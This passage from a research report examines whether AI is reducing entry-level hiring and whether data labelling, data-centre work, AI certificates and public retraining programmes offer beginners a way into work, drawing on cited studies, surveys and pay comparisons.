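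This is the strongest evidence so far that an AI tool makes firms hire fewer beginners, because the timing of the reviews removes most of the difference between eager adopters and other firms. Reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or on hiring of accountants after it. Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters were already hiring more people before the tool existed, which helps to explain why Baird and colleagues found more entry-level hiring at firms with Copilot.

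The estimates do not show that AI caused the whole slump. Among firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, and Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring to wider conditions. They also studied only large firms, and young engineers may have found jobs at smaller ones.

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable change in the education or experience of the junior engineers firms hired, whereas Westby and colleagues found employers asking for more. The findings may differ because job adverts list qualifications that firms end up doing without. Newly hired experienced engineers, however, had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's degree or doctorate. The firms seem to have become more selective about senior engineers and reduced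 the number of juniors.

Accounts of individual employers are more dramatic but harder to check. In his Silicon Continent essay *The AI Becker problem*, Garicano writes that a technology executive told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that his company had stopped hiring engineers below a level that usually takes three to seven years to reach. In interviews for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers described companies preferring one senior with AI to several juniors, because training now looks expensive by comparison. Only some blamed AI, and others described a tight market.

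Growing firms may still take on more beginners. In the German survey, 11.3% of firms with rising revenue expected AI to increase their entry-level hiring, compared with 4.5% of firms with mixed or flat revenue. That difference is not statistically significant after allowing for the number of comparisons.

### Why a firm may leave training to its rivals

A firm can have a good reason to cut junior hiring even if this hurts the industry as a whole. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little incentive to pay for general skills, because a rival can hire the worker once she is trained. In Lambert and Schindler's formula, a senior's value to the firm is the yearly amount she brings in above her wage, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate at which seniors leave. Poaching raises the leaving rate and so lowers her value. If a senior brings in 20 more than she earns,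 the discount rate is 5% and 15% of seniors leave each year, she is worth 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100. If rivals start poaching and 35% leave, she is worth 20 ÷ 0.40 = 50. In the earlier example without AI, the value of a junior would then fall from 30 to 5.

Professional firms used to accept the risk that juniors would leave once trained, because the juniors' work covered their salaries while they learned. In Garicano's example, a law firm charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review, which covers her salary and keeps her at the firm long enough to become skilled. If AI does the review, her training becomes a pure cost, and hiring trained lawyers from competitors looks more attractive. But if most firms do this, there will soon be fewer trained lawyers to hire.

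The problem is smaller when much of what a worker knows is useful only at her own firm. Raymond and Dillon found that outside hiring for experienced engineering roles fell by about 13% after firms adopted Copilot, while hiring from within did not change. This suggests that knowledge of a firm's own systems has become relatively more valuable, which gives firms some reason to keep developing their own people. A junior hired today could become an insider with that knowledge, but so far the same firms have cut junior engineering posts.

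Competing firms could also fund training jointly, as Garicano suggests, and public apprenticeship schemes can cover part of the cost. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts under which trainees would accept lower pay for a time after they qualify. The lower pay would replace menial work as the way trainees pay for their training, but it would leave young people with much of the cost.

### Signs that training is collapsing or adapting

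A fall in junior hiring could be the start of a collapse in training or a step towards a different kind of training. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* describes how training might adapt. Medical residents treat patients from the start, with coaching from senior doctors, and gradually gain independence. A trainee lawyer could similarly work on client problems in her first year instead of spending years on document review. However, Ide lists residencies among the jobs in which trainees work long hours for low pay in exchange for learning. Law firms could copy the model only if clients would pay enough for supervised first-year work, or if somebody else covered the difference.

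The following measures would help to tell the two outcomes apart.

| Measure | If training is collapsing | If training is adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Junior hiring when the wider market recovers | Stays low | Recovers, perhaps in different roles |
| First-year duties | Routine work disappears and little replaces it | Supervised judgement comes earlier |
| Where beginners work | More of them end up with weaker mentors | The best teams still take them |
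| Progress to senior level | Fewer get there, or they arrive less able | As many get there, possibly sooner |
| Pay of mid-level staff | Rises steeply because few people have experience | Rises in line with what they produce |

No single measure can show whether employers are still training beginners. Shorter training could mean that AI helps people learn faster, but Garicano and Rayo also predict it when experts have less left to teach. Davis found a growing pay premium for experience, which could reflect a scarcity of experienced workers but would also appear if AI made them more productive. Researchers would need to follow the same people from their first jobs, recording who supervised them, when they were promoted and how well they then did the work.

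Much of this evidence can't exist yet. People who started in 2023 have about three years' experience now and won't have seven until 2030, so a shortage of mid-level staff caused by the cuts since ChatGPT's release would only just be starting to show.

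## Data labelling, AI training and data-centre work as ways in

If employers train fewer beginners, AI-related jobs that don't require a technical degree matter more. Most of these jobs are in data labelling or data centres. Data labellers, whom platforms increasingly call AI trainers, work at a computer, often from home, and make up more than half of LinkedIn's count of new AI jobs. Social Media Today reports that data annotator came fourth on LinkedIn's 2026 list of fast-rising American roles. Building and running data centres is manual or technical work at a fixed site.

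### Who hires labellers

The companies that build AI models mostly buy their training data from specialist suppliers. Scale AI recruits labellers through its platforms Outlier and Remotasks, and Surge AI has a platform called Data Annotation Tech. Mercor finds professionals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Outsourcing firms such as Telus and GlobalLogic employ people to rate Google's search results and chatbot answers.

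There can be further layers below these. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and TechEquity, a campaign group, found that GlobalLogic also uses at least seven staffing firms. One person rating Google's answers may therefore get paid holidays while another doing the same job gets none. The two organisations surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 45% were part-time employees, 36% full-time employees and 19% independent contractors.

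In lower-income countries, some labellers work in the offices of outsourcing firms. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) finds that most instead use global platforms such as Microworkers and Appen, which offer very small tasks and treat each person as an independent supplier. *Ghostcrafting AI* (2025), a study of Bangladeshi platform workers, observed classes at computer training centres in Dhaka, so some people spend time, and perhaps money, preparing for this work.

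### From application to payment

Recruiters often approach people who have never thought of working in AI. According to Nieman Lab, Carla McCanna had just finished a master's degree in journalism when Outlier wrote to her through Handshake, a careers site her university used. The recruiter wanted her writing and fact-checking skills, though she had no experience of data work or the technology industry.

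The journalist Josh Dzieza (2026), who interviewed more than 30 workers for The Verge and New York Magazine, describes what happens next at Mercor. An applicant talks on camera to an AI interviewer, which asks about their résumé. If Mercor makes an offer, the worker signs a contract, passes a background check and installs software that monitors their computer. Many platforms also set tests. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a television worker reports filling out ten applications and spending 20 unpaid hours on tests before getting a first contract in September 2025. In the American survey, 53% of workers were not paid for qualifying tests.

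Once on a project, a worker may write a request someone might make to a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a rubric, which is a detailed checklist of what makes an answer good. For a request to summarise a lease, the rubric might give points for stating the notice period and take points away for inventing a clause. Other workers review the rubric or use it to grade the model's answers. AI companies want rubrics because there is no automatic test of whether a legal summary or an advert is good, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Some projects pay only for requests that the model gets wrong, which get harder to find as models improve.

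Suppliers set a target time for each task. Mercor's software records working time to the second, and the company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Some workers told Dzieza that they turned the software off and worked unpaid to appear fast enough. In the American survey, 69% of workers had target times, and more than half of those thought the targets were often too short for accurate work. Nearly a third had been suspended at some point, usually without pay.

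The work also comes and goes, largely because of how AI companies order data. A company whose model is weak at chemistry buys a batch of chemistry tasks, pauses to see whether the model has improved, and then orders something slightly different or stops. Katya, a former content marketer, enjoyed her first Mercor project and planned to rent a flat on the income. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She has applied for dozens of Mercor projects and been accepted for three. Platforms can interview as many people as they like at almost no cost, so passing an interview does not guarantee work.

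### What the work pays

Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports that platforms offer specialists $100 an hour or more, and Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes even higher rates. The table compares these advertised top rates with what other workers have received. It includes two research papers that report their labellers' pay, *TRACER* (2026) and *SafeTutors* (2026), and a study of the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya, *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021).

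| Worker | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, advertised rate, October 2026 | $400 | PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) |
| Copywriter, advertised rate | from $45 | Dzieza |
| Median American data worker, 2025 | $15 | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Doctoral student with teaching experience | $15 | *SafeTutors* |
| Science or engineering graduate on a crowd-work platform | $10 | *SafeTutors* |
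| Labeller with a two-year degree and a year's experience, paid in yuan | about $7 | *TRACER* |
| Entry-level labeller at Sama in Nairobi, 2020, including benefits | about $1.50 | Atkin and colleagues |

The Kenyan figure is $301 a month divided by 22 nine-hour shifts. It was about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage, so a rate that is low by American standards can still be good pay locally. But conditions there are disputed too. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyan labellers have formed a Data Labelers Association to fight low pay.

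The American median overstates what people earn for their time. Two thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. Someone paid $15 an hour for the median 29 hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting reduce the hourly rate to $13.59, and eight reduce it to $11.76. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

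The survey is small and probably over-represents dissatisfied workers. The union tested it on its own members, then circulated it on social media and through workers' networks. It reached few of the highly paid specialists. Many respondents still valued the work, especially its flexibility. About a third had a disability, and some couldn't have worked outside the home.

### From general workers to specialists

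The best-paid work now goes to people with a profession. In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody (2026), argued in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models improve. He obviously benefits if investors believe this, but buyers do seem to be shifting towards specialists. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, carried out what Gazetteer SF called a "sort-and-cull", laying off about 500 annotators, mostly generalists, while recruiting specialists.

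The shift from non-graduates to graduates is smaller than it appears. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that more than 70% of the American workers who rated answers for an Anthropic study in 2022 already had an undergraduate or master's degree. Suppliers do now seem willing to pay much more for particular kinds of expertise, but a degree alone doesn't bring the higher rate. In the American survey, one worker with a PhD had answered a call for biology experts and ended up doing the same tasks as people without degrees.

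AI has taken over some of the simpler labelling. As early as 2022, Anthropic had a model judge which of two answers was less harmful, a job it had previously given to people, and trained later models on those judgements. Much routine work remains, though. In late 2025, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta through Mercor, and another of Dzieza's interviewees marked, to the millisecond, when people in recordings began and stopped speaking. Some of the labels that people are hired to produce may come from AI. All the data companies forbid workers to use it, but one retail expert admitted that, under time pressure, she had asked a chatbot to help write her tasks.

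Specialists can also run out of work quickly. A man with a master's degree in linguistics had steady work for a year writing rubrics for questions that models got wrong. By late 2025 the models were finding the right papers on obscure theories and Indigenous languages, and the project ended. The platforms then wanted doctors, teachers and human-resources managers, and he had been out of work for five months when he spoke to Dzieza. Demand for experts could rise overall, as Foody forecasts, while individual specialists still lose work as models improve in their fields.

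The higher rates are for tacit knowledge that new graduates mostly lack. That leaves them the lower-paid jobs, where their competitors include unemployed professionals and workers in countries with lower wages.

### Disputes over contractor status

The outcome of several American lawsuits depends on whether labellers are really independent contractors, who have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or unemployment benefit. When Mercor ended the Meta tagging project in November 2025, it invited the workers to a new one with the same tasks, at $16 an hour instead of $21. That was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively recruit in those states but that people already on the project could carry on at the lower rate.

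California treats a worker as an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the person runs an independent business of the same kind. In December 2024, Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI labeller, sued the company under this test. He alleged that Scale took screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks overran and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. Scale denied the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. The fund covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, sees the settlement as a sign that the test is hard for companies like Scale to pass. Because the parties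 settled, no court ruled on whether Scale passed it.

Mercor faces similar claims. A suit filed in Texas in May 2026 alleges that it misclassified more than 30,000 workers (Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor asked the judge to send the case to private arbitration (Morse (2026), in *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, there may be no public ruling in this case either. Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that projects by nature can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who had expected a full-time job. That describes the contracts fairly, but it does less to answer workers who said managers expected them to respond at all hours and dropped those who were slow.

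Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires suppliers to pay labellers at least $16 an hour, and OpenAI said it has strict rules for suppliers on safety and fair pay. Workers have trouble using these rules because suppliers often don't tell them whose model they are training.

The largest recent job losses among labellers were in Kenya. In February 2026, workers at Sama told journalists that they had seen private footage, some of it sexual, recorded by Meta's smart glasses. About two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama (Ars Technica, *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex*, 2026). Sama then gave notice to 1,108 people in Nairobi (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). In November, Perrigo reported that the company was closing (*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, 2026). Even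 labellers with salaries and office jobs depended on one or two large customers.

### Does labelling lead to other jobs?

Labelling gives workers experience that AI companies need. Combs (2025), in *AI contract workers seldom recognised but have growing importance, report says*, describes research in which the consultancy Oxford Economics calls annotators a key enabler of AI growth. But confidentiality agreements make that experience hard to use. Workers often can't name the client or describe the project on a résumé, so the next employer can't judge what they did. Matthew McMullen, an industry executive, told Dzieza that this secrecy also keeps pay down, because workers can't show what they are worth.

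Promotion seems uncommon. Most of those interviewed for the American survey saw no clear way to advance, and respondents had spent a median of one year with their current employer. In one exception, Scale hired Chloe Agape as a contractor in November 2023, then gave her a full-time hourly job in March 2024 and a salaried one that June. She later sued the company over her pay, alleging that she did similar work in all three positions, according to Gazetteer SF.

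Much better evidence comes from Kenya, where Atkin and colleagues ran a randomised trial with Sama before the company's recent troubles. They split 1,115 low-income applicants, all aged 18 to 35 with a high school certificate, into three groups. One group got a ten-day course in digital work. A second got the same course and a referral for a job at Sama, and about half of that group went on to work there. The third group got neither.

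After about two and a half years, people who got the course and referral earned 37% more than the comparison group, which got neither, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. Most of the gain came from working 22% more hours, as earnings per hour were only about 12% higher (1.37 ÷ 1.22). The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. People who got only the course were earning less than the comparison group after 16 months and were not clearly ahead at the end, so the benefit came from the job.

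People who had worked at Sama and left also had substantially higher earnings, which suggests that other employers valued the experience. But the researchers did not randomly assign who left, and people may have left because they had found something better. At the end of the study, 37% of the referral group still worked at Sama, so part of the group's gain came from jobs that have since disappeared.

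The result may also not carry over to American freelancers. Sama gave people with little or no formal work history an office, a salary, colleagues and an employer they could name on a résumé. A contractor working from home under a codename gets almost none of this. If the Sama job helped because it was a normal first job, labelling on a platform would help much less.

### Building and running data centres

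Most data-centre jobs exist only while the site is under construction. In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, estimated that a typical American data centre employed 1,688 local workers during construction and afterwards supported 157 local jobs a year, including some at suppliers. That is nearly 11 construction workers for each lasting job. The largest AI sites are much bigger than the typical centre in that estimate, so the ratio is a more useful guide to current projects than the job totals.

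The construction jobs are mostly in skilled trades. An American electrician usually needs a high school diploma and a four- or five-year apprenticeship, with about 2,000 hours of paid work each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put electricians' median pay at $62,350 a year in May 2024. Electricians can move to hospital or housing projects if data-centre building slows, so the trade is safer than a job tied to a single site. But the training is long for someone who hoped to be an analyst next year.

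Lasting jobs in data centres include technicians, who replace failed servers, run cables and respond to alarms, and maintenance staff, who look after the power and cooling. For roles that don't require a bachelor's degree, employers may ask for a certificate in computer hardware or some experience with electrical equipment, which people can get in months. Technicians work shifts because data centres run day and night.

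Location is the main barrier to data-centre work. Northern Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world, so people there can change employers without moving house. Near an isolated site there may be only one employer, with about a hundred jobs, and anyone who loses one has to relocate or change occupation. Labelling jobs attract thousands of applicants because anyone with a laptop can apply.

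### A year's income from each route

The table compares a year's pre-tax earnings in the United States. The labelling rates for generalists are medians from the union's survey, and the electrician's hourly rate is the official median. The other rates and all the figures for weeks are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for someone with ordinary luck.

| Route | Assumptions | Income in a year |
|---|---|---|
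| General labeller, part or full time | $15 an hour, 29 paid hours, 52 weeks | $22,620 |
| General labeller, independent contractor | $20.50 an hour, 29 paid hours, 52 weeks | $30,914 |
| Specialist AI trainer | $100 an hour, 15 paid hours, 26 weeks | $39,000 |
| First-year electrical apprentice | $15 an hour, 40 hours, 52 weeks | $31,200 |
| Data-centre technician | $25 an hour, 40 hours, 52 weeks | $52,000 |
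| Qualified electrician on construction sites | $29.98 an hour, 40 hours, 44 weeks | $52,765 |

The contractor's figure is less favourable than it looks. Contractors pay both the worker's and the employer's share of social security taxes, which is about $4,400 on that income, while an employee would pay about $2,400. They also rarely work all 52 weeks, and a contractor who works 35 weeks earns only about $20,800.

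The specialist's income depends almost entirely on hours. At $100 an hour, a lawyer or chemist needs about 620 paid hours a year, or 12 a week, to match the electrician's full-year median of $62,350. Some people earn far more, including a playwright Dzieza met who was making $10,000 a month. This is good money as a supplement to a professional job, but it is not an entry-level wage, because the platforms are paying for experience that workers already have.

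A beginner is choosing between general labelling, an apprenticeship and a technician job. The technician earns more than twice as much as the labeller, and the apprentice earns more than the labeller in the first year and finishes with a qualification. But a labeller can start within weeks, work from home and keep applying for other jobs, so labelling makes sense as a stopgap. For some people with disabilities or children to look after, it may be the only option of the three.

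### Tracking what happens next

To find out whether these jobs lead to better ones, researchers would have to track workers for at least three to five years and compare them with similar applicants who were not accepted. American wage records don't cover most platform workers, because states collect these records from employers and contractors aren't employees. Tax records do include contractors' income, and researchers could link them to the platforms' lists of applicants.

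Labelling platforms already give applicants scored tests, so researchers could compare people who just passed with people who just failed, since the two groups are probably much alike. If those who just passed had better jobs three years later, in work unconnected with the platform, labelling would have been a first step. If their earnings fell back to the level of those who just failed as soon as the tasks stopped, it would have been only a temporary source of income. Researchers would need to study graduates hoping to enter an office career separately from lawyers earning extra money, because the results could differ.

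A trial of this kind is under way for a wider group of jobs. IGC's *Matching digital service export jobs in Kenya* describes a project with a Kenyan recruitment agency that randomly chooses which applicants appear on the shortlists sent to firms serving customers abroad. The project is measuring the effects on applicants' earnings, skills and later moves to better jobs. An equivalent study of data centres would follow construction apprentices and technicians after a site opens, and record how many finish their training, find their next job nearby or have to leave the area.

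## Do AI skills, certificates and retraining help outsiders get hired?

Labelling platforms and data centres take people who know little about AI. Employers ask for AI skills in many other AI-adjacent roles and in a growing number of ordinary office jobs, so people often advise outsiders to take a course and put it on their CV. That advice works only if employers respond to the skills on the CV and the training leads to better jobs. The evidence on CVs is recent and inconsistent. There is better evidence on training, but most of it comes from older programmes unrelated to AI.

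### Choosing between two CVs

In August and September 2025, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) surveyed 1,725 people with hiring experience for *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*. Of these, 921 were in the United Kingdom and 729 in the United States. The other 75 may have been in Germany, which the abstract also mentions. Each participant was hiring for one imaginary job, as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. They saw 10 to 15 pairs of invented CVs and had to pick one candidate from each pair to interview, making 22,195 choices in all.

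The researchers randomly varied the AI skills on one CV in the pair. Some candidates had none, some only listed them, and others had a certificate from LinkedIn Learning, a university or a technology company. The skills for office assistants included automated reporting and AI-powered scheduling, while those for software engineers included building language models into applications.

The recruiter has to choose one of the two candidates, so a candidate with no advantage gets the interview 50% of the time. AI skills raised that chance by roughly 8 to 15 percentage points. With a company certificate, for example, it was 62%.

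| Role | Chance of interview with AI skills | Chance for a 60-year-old without AI skills | Recruiters with a negative view of AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60–72% | 38% | 22.0% |
| Office assistant | 55–60% | 35% | 24.8% |
| Graphic designer | 50–62% | 30% | 43.8% |

The second column of figures is for candidates aged about 60 competing with otherwise similar candidates aged about 32. AI skills brought older office assistants back to around 50%. They did much the same for older software engineers with certificates, although the paper gives 44–50% in one place and 50–55% in another. Older graphic designers gained least. Recruiters for design jobs were much more sceptical of AI, perhaps because they doubted the creative ability of people who rely on image generators.

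AI skills also helped candidates without a bachelor's degree, especially office assistants. Stephany and colleagues conclude that a university certificate can partly replace a missing degree for office assistants, but their estimates support this only weakly. In their model's reference case, an office assistant with less education has a 48% chance of an interview without AI skills, 70% if she simply lists them and 72% with the university certificate. The difference between 70% and 72% is well within the margin of error. For most people, a certificate added little beyond listing the skills, and LinkedIn certificates did worse than uncertified skills in all six groups of older or less-educated candidates.

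The recruiter's own use of AI mattered more. Among recruiters who used AI at least weekly, software engineers with AI skills had a chance of nearly 75%. Among those who used it monthly or less, the chances for all roles were mostly between 50% and 55%.

The younger office assistants had three to five years' experience in similar jobs, and the researchers built the other profiles along the same lines, so these candidates were not really outsiders. Even those without certificates had descriptions of past jobs that backed up their AI skills, which a beginner could not honestly copy. The recruiters had nothing at stake and could not reject both candidates, as real employers usually do. The Microsoft AI Economy Institute funded the study.

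### Applying for real jobs

For *The Elusive Returns to AI Skills*, Firpo, Niemann and Danilov (2025) sent 1,185 applications to real British vacancies, adding advanced AI qualifications to a random subset of the applications. They found no significant difference overall in how often employers replied. The jobs were entry-level and asked for no more than a year's experience, so this test is closer to a beginner's situation than the paired CVs are. However, the applications date from 2021, before ChatGPT, when few employers outside technology were looking for AI skills.

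The results varied by type of job. According to the economics blog post *Did employers value an AI-related qualification in 2021?* (2026), 24% of marketing applications with AI qualifications got a positive reply, against 12% of those without. In engineering, the figures were 20% and 8%. The post reports no significant effect in finance, human resources, IT or logistics. It warns against reading much into these differences, because testing many groups produces some positive results by luck. Six types of job and two measures of success make 12 comparisons. If the qualifications did nothing and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46).

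Firpo and his co-authors also surveyed more than 700 people with hiring experience to check that employers would notice the qualifications. The respondents did notice them, and took them as a sign of stronger technical skills but weaker social skills. For a junior post that involves clients, the two impressions could cancel each other out.

By contrast, in another British study, Anglia Ruskin University's *AI knowledge gets your foot in the door*, the economist Nick Drydakis reports that applicants with AI knowledge were significantly more likely to get an interview. The jobs that shortlisted them also paid 12% to 13% more. AI skills therefore seem to help some applicants some of the time, but there isn't enough evidence from real vacancies since ChatGPT's release to say how much they help a beginner. *The Demand for Artificial Intelligence Ability*, an experiment registered by researchers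 in Hong Kong, Britain and the United States, was designed to provide some of this evidence by tracking replies to fictitious applications during 2026.

### Why a signal fades

In the paired-CV experiment, a gain for one candidate is a loss for the other, so if both list AI skills and are otherwise alike, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. In a real labour market, the value of listing AI skills can also disappear because employers learn less from a claim as more people make it.

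Suppose that 100 people apply for a job and 36 of them can use AI well. The figures below are invented.

| Applicants who list AI skills | Able applicants among them | Chance that someone who lists them is able | Chance that someone who doesn't is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 25% |
| 90 | 36 | 40% | 0% |
| 100 | 36 | 36% | – |

An employer learns a lot from a claim of AI skills when only 20 applicants make it. Once 90 do, the claim does little to set an applicant apart, but anyone who leaves it out is rejected.

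In April 2023, the freelance job site Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job in one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied its effects in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. Before the tool, a letter that closely matched the job description was a sign of a promising applicant. With it, people wrote better-matched letters, and those who had written the weakest ones improved most. Access also seems to have raised a worker's chance of a reply by about 5%, though that estimate is fragile.

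Employers relied less on the letters after the tool's launch. The correlation between a well-matched letter and a reply fell by 52%, starting within the first month. The fall also applied to letters written without the tool, since employers could not tell them apart. Employers gave more weight to workers' ratings from past jobs on the site, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The total number of hires did not detectably change. Newcomers had no ratings, so the tool may have left them worse off even though it made applying easier.

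AI certificates could do little to set applicants apart if they are cheap and nearly everyone passes. Evidence of work is harder to fake. In *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026), an Associated Press report, Jack Zemke describes sending out hundreds of applications with little response. Days before he graduated, he talked about a group project on an AI-powered search tool at an engineering conference, and a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI within the company. A year later he moved to an AI start-up. Because he had studied computer science, his story shows how a graduate can prove technical skill, but it is weaker evidence about people who have none.

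### Public retraining in the United States

The main American source of public money for retraining is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA). Most participants get help looking for work, and a smaller number get a voucher for a course if a caseworker approves it. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, matched each trainee with someone who had received only job-search help. Both had left the programme in the same year and came from the same broad occupation with similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, education, location and other characteristics.

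In the three quarters after training, people from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more a quarter than their matches. Those who had trained for another highly exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less. In the newest version of the study, with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of the increase to people moving into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part to courses in skills that complement AI.

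The researchers count any occupation with a high exposure score as "AI-intensive" work. Harvard Gazette (2025) lists customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks among the most common exposed occupations in the sample, so a laid-off cashier who trains as an office clerk is moving into AI-intensive work. The lower return for such work suggests that retraining has helped exposed workers mainly by getting them out of exposed work, which is discouraging for someone hoping for an office career. It doesn't show that courses in building or installing AI pay badly.

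The study also measures pay better than hiring. The main sample includes only people who had earnings in every quarter the researchers observed, before and after the programme, so it leaves out anyone who trained and then found no work. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers relaxed this rule. Only 22% of the training records had complete occupation codes, and the follow-up lasted less than a year. The gains were largest when employers were short of workers. Hyman and colleagues think a course may be a more valuable signal when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. The same course might help less in the present low-hire market.

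Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, are more pessimistic about the programme as a whole. They studied about 23 million completed periods of participation, and only about 5% of participants had received any training. Where the records include occupations and industries, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. They scored each person's change in pay and in the amount of routine work in their job on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no change. The median was 0.01. Some of the wage gains may be people recovering from an unusually bad year, a problem that Hyman and colleagues reduce by using a comparison group.

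Apprenticeships had the best results in these records, but they made up only 2% of WIOA training in 2023–24. Paid on-the-job training, in which public money covers part of a new recruit's wage, made up less than 10%. Apprentices have already persuaded an employer to hire them, so some of their success would probably have happened anyway.

### Training for one industry

Randomised trials give clearer evidence, and the best results come from "sectoral" programmes, which train people for jobs in a particular local industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four evaluations covering 6,465 people, most of them without a degree. In the year after training, applicants randomly offered a place earned 14% to 38% more than those turned away. In the evaluations with longer follow-ups, much of the gain lasted for years.

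Of these programmes, Per Scholas is the most similar to a short AI course. It trains low-income adults in New York for IT support jobs over 15 weeks, leading to certificates that employers recognise. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) covers a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 700 applicants between 2011 and 2013. Over ten years, those offered the programme earned about $42,000 more than the others, a gain of 16%. The yearly difference was still 15% in year eight but no longer statistically significant in years nine and ten.

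Year Up, a full-year programme for people aged 18 to 24, combines six months of classes with a six-month internship, often at a large company. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Year Up’s Original Model* (2026) reports that participants earned 30% more than the comparison group in the seventh year, though about 75% of each group had a job. Katz and colleagues also found, more generally, that earnings gains came mainly from better-paid jobs and less from higher employment.

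Besides teaching, staff on these programmes know what local employers need, prepare people for interviews and help to place them. The programmes also select applicants carefully. Per Scholas looks for people who can finish the course but would struggle to get an IT job without it, so the results may not apply to everyone who signs up for an online course.

The model is also hard to copy. The research organisation MDRC found that, of the four organisations in the same experiment, only Per Scholas was still raising earnings in 2017 and 2018. A cheaper version of Year Up had no effect on earnings after three years.

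Coding boot camps offered a faster route into technology in the 2010s, and usually advertised a placement rate, the share of graduates who found a suitable job. In 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against BloomTech, a well-known school formerly called Lambda School. According to the Bureau, the school advertised placement rates of 71% to 86% but privately reported figures closer to 50% to investors. Demand for programmers then fell just as many newly trained people arrived. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1%, and attribute it partly to the number of students who enrolled during the boom. People training for today's AI roles also risk finishing when demand has fallen and many others have the same training.

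### What an additional hire costs

Even an accurate placement rate is a poor measure of a course, because some graduates would have found work without it. In the third year of the Per Scholas trial, 81% of people offered the programme had a job, against 75% of the comparison group. The programme costs about $8,000 a person in 2025 dollars.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cost per participant in work ($8,000 ÷ 0.81) | about $9,900 |
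| Cost per additional person in work ($8,000 ÷ 0.06) | about $133,000 |
| Extra earnings over ten years per dollar spent ($42,000 ÷ $8,000) | about $5.25 |

For every 100 people offered a place, 81 had a job but only six had one because of the programme, so the cost per additional worker is about 13 times what the placement rate suggests. The employment gain later disappeared, as it had in the Year Up trial by the seventh year. The programme was still good value because it moved people into better-paid jobs, but the results are discouraging for anyone who only wants to know whether it gets people hired.

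A short AI course would cost far less. If it cost $300 per student and got one extra person in 100 hired, it would cost $30,000 per additional hire, less than a quarter of the Per Scholas figure. If it didn't get anyone extra hired, it would waste students' time even if it were free.

### Courses and apprenticeships since 2025

Governments and AI companies have set large targets for AI training. In June 2025 the British government and a group of technology companies announced a plan to train 7.5 million workers in AI skills by 2030. That September OpenAI said it would certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Reaching either target would not show that anyone had been hired, because both count only people trained or certified. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan for more than a million new apprentices a year. That target tracks hiring more closely, because an apprentice has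 a job from the first day, though some of these people would have found one anyway.

American public training has the same measurement problem. Jacobs and Canedy put the cost of WIOA's training vouchers at $500 million a year for about 200,000 people, or roughly $2,500 each. Voucher holders can choose from more than 75,000 programmes that don't publish comparable results. About 70% of recent WIOA participants had a job within a year of leaving, but there is no comparison group to show how many would have had one anyway.

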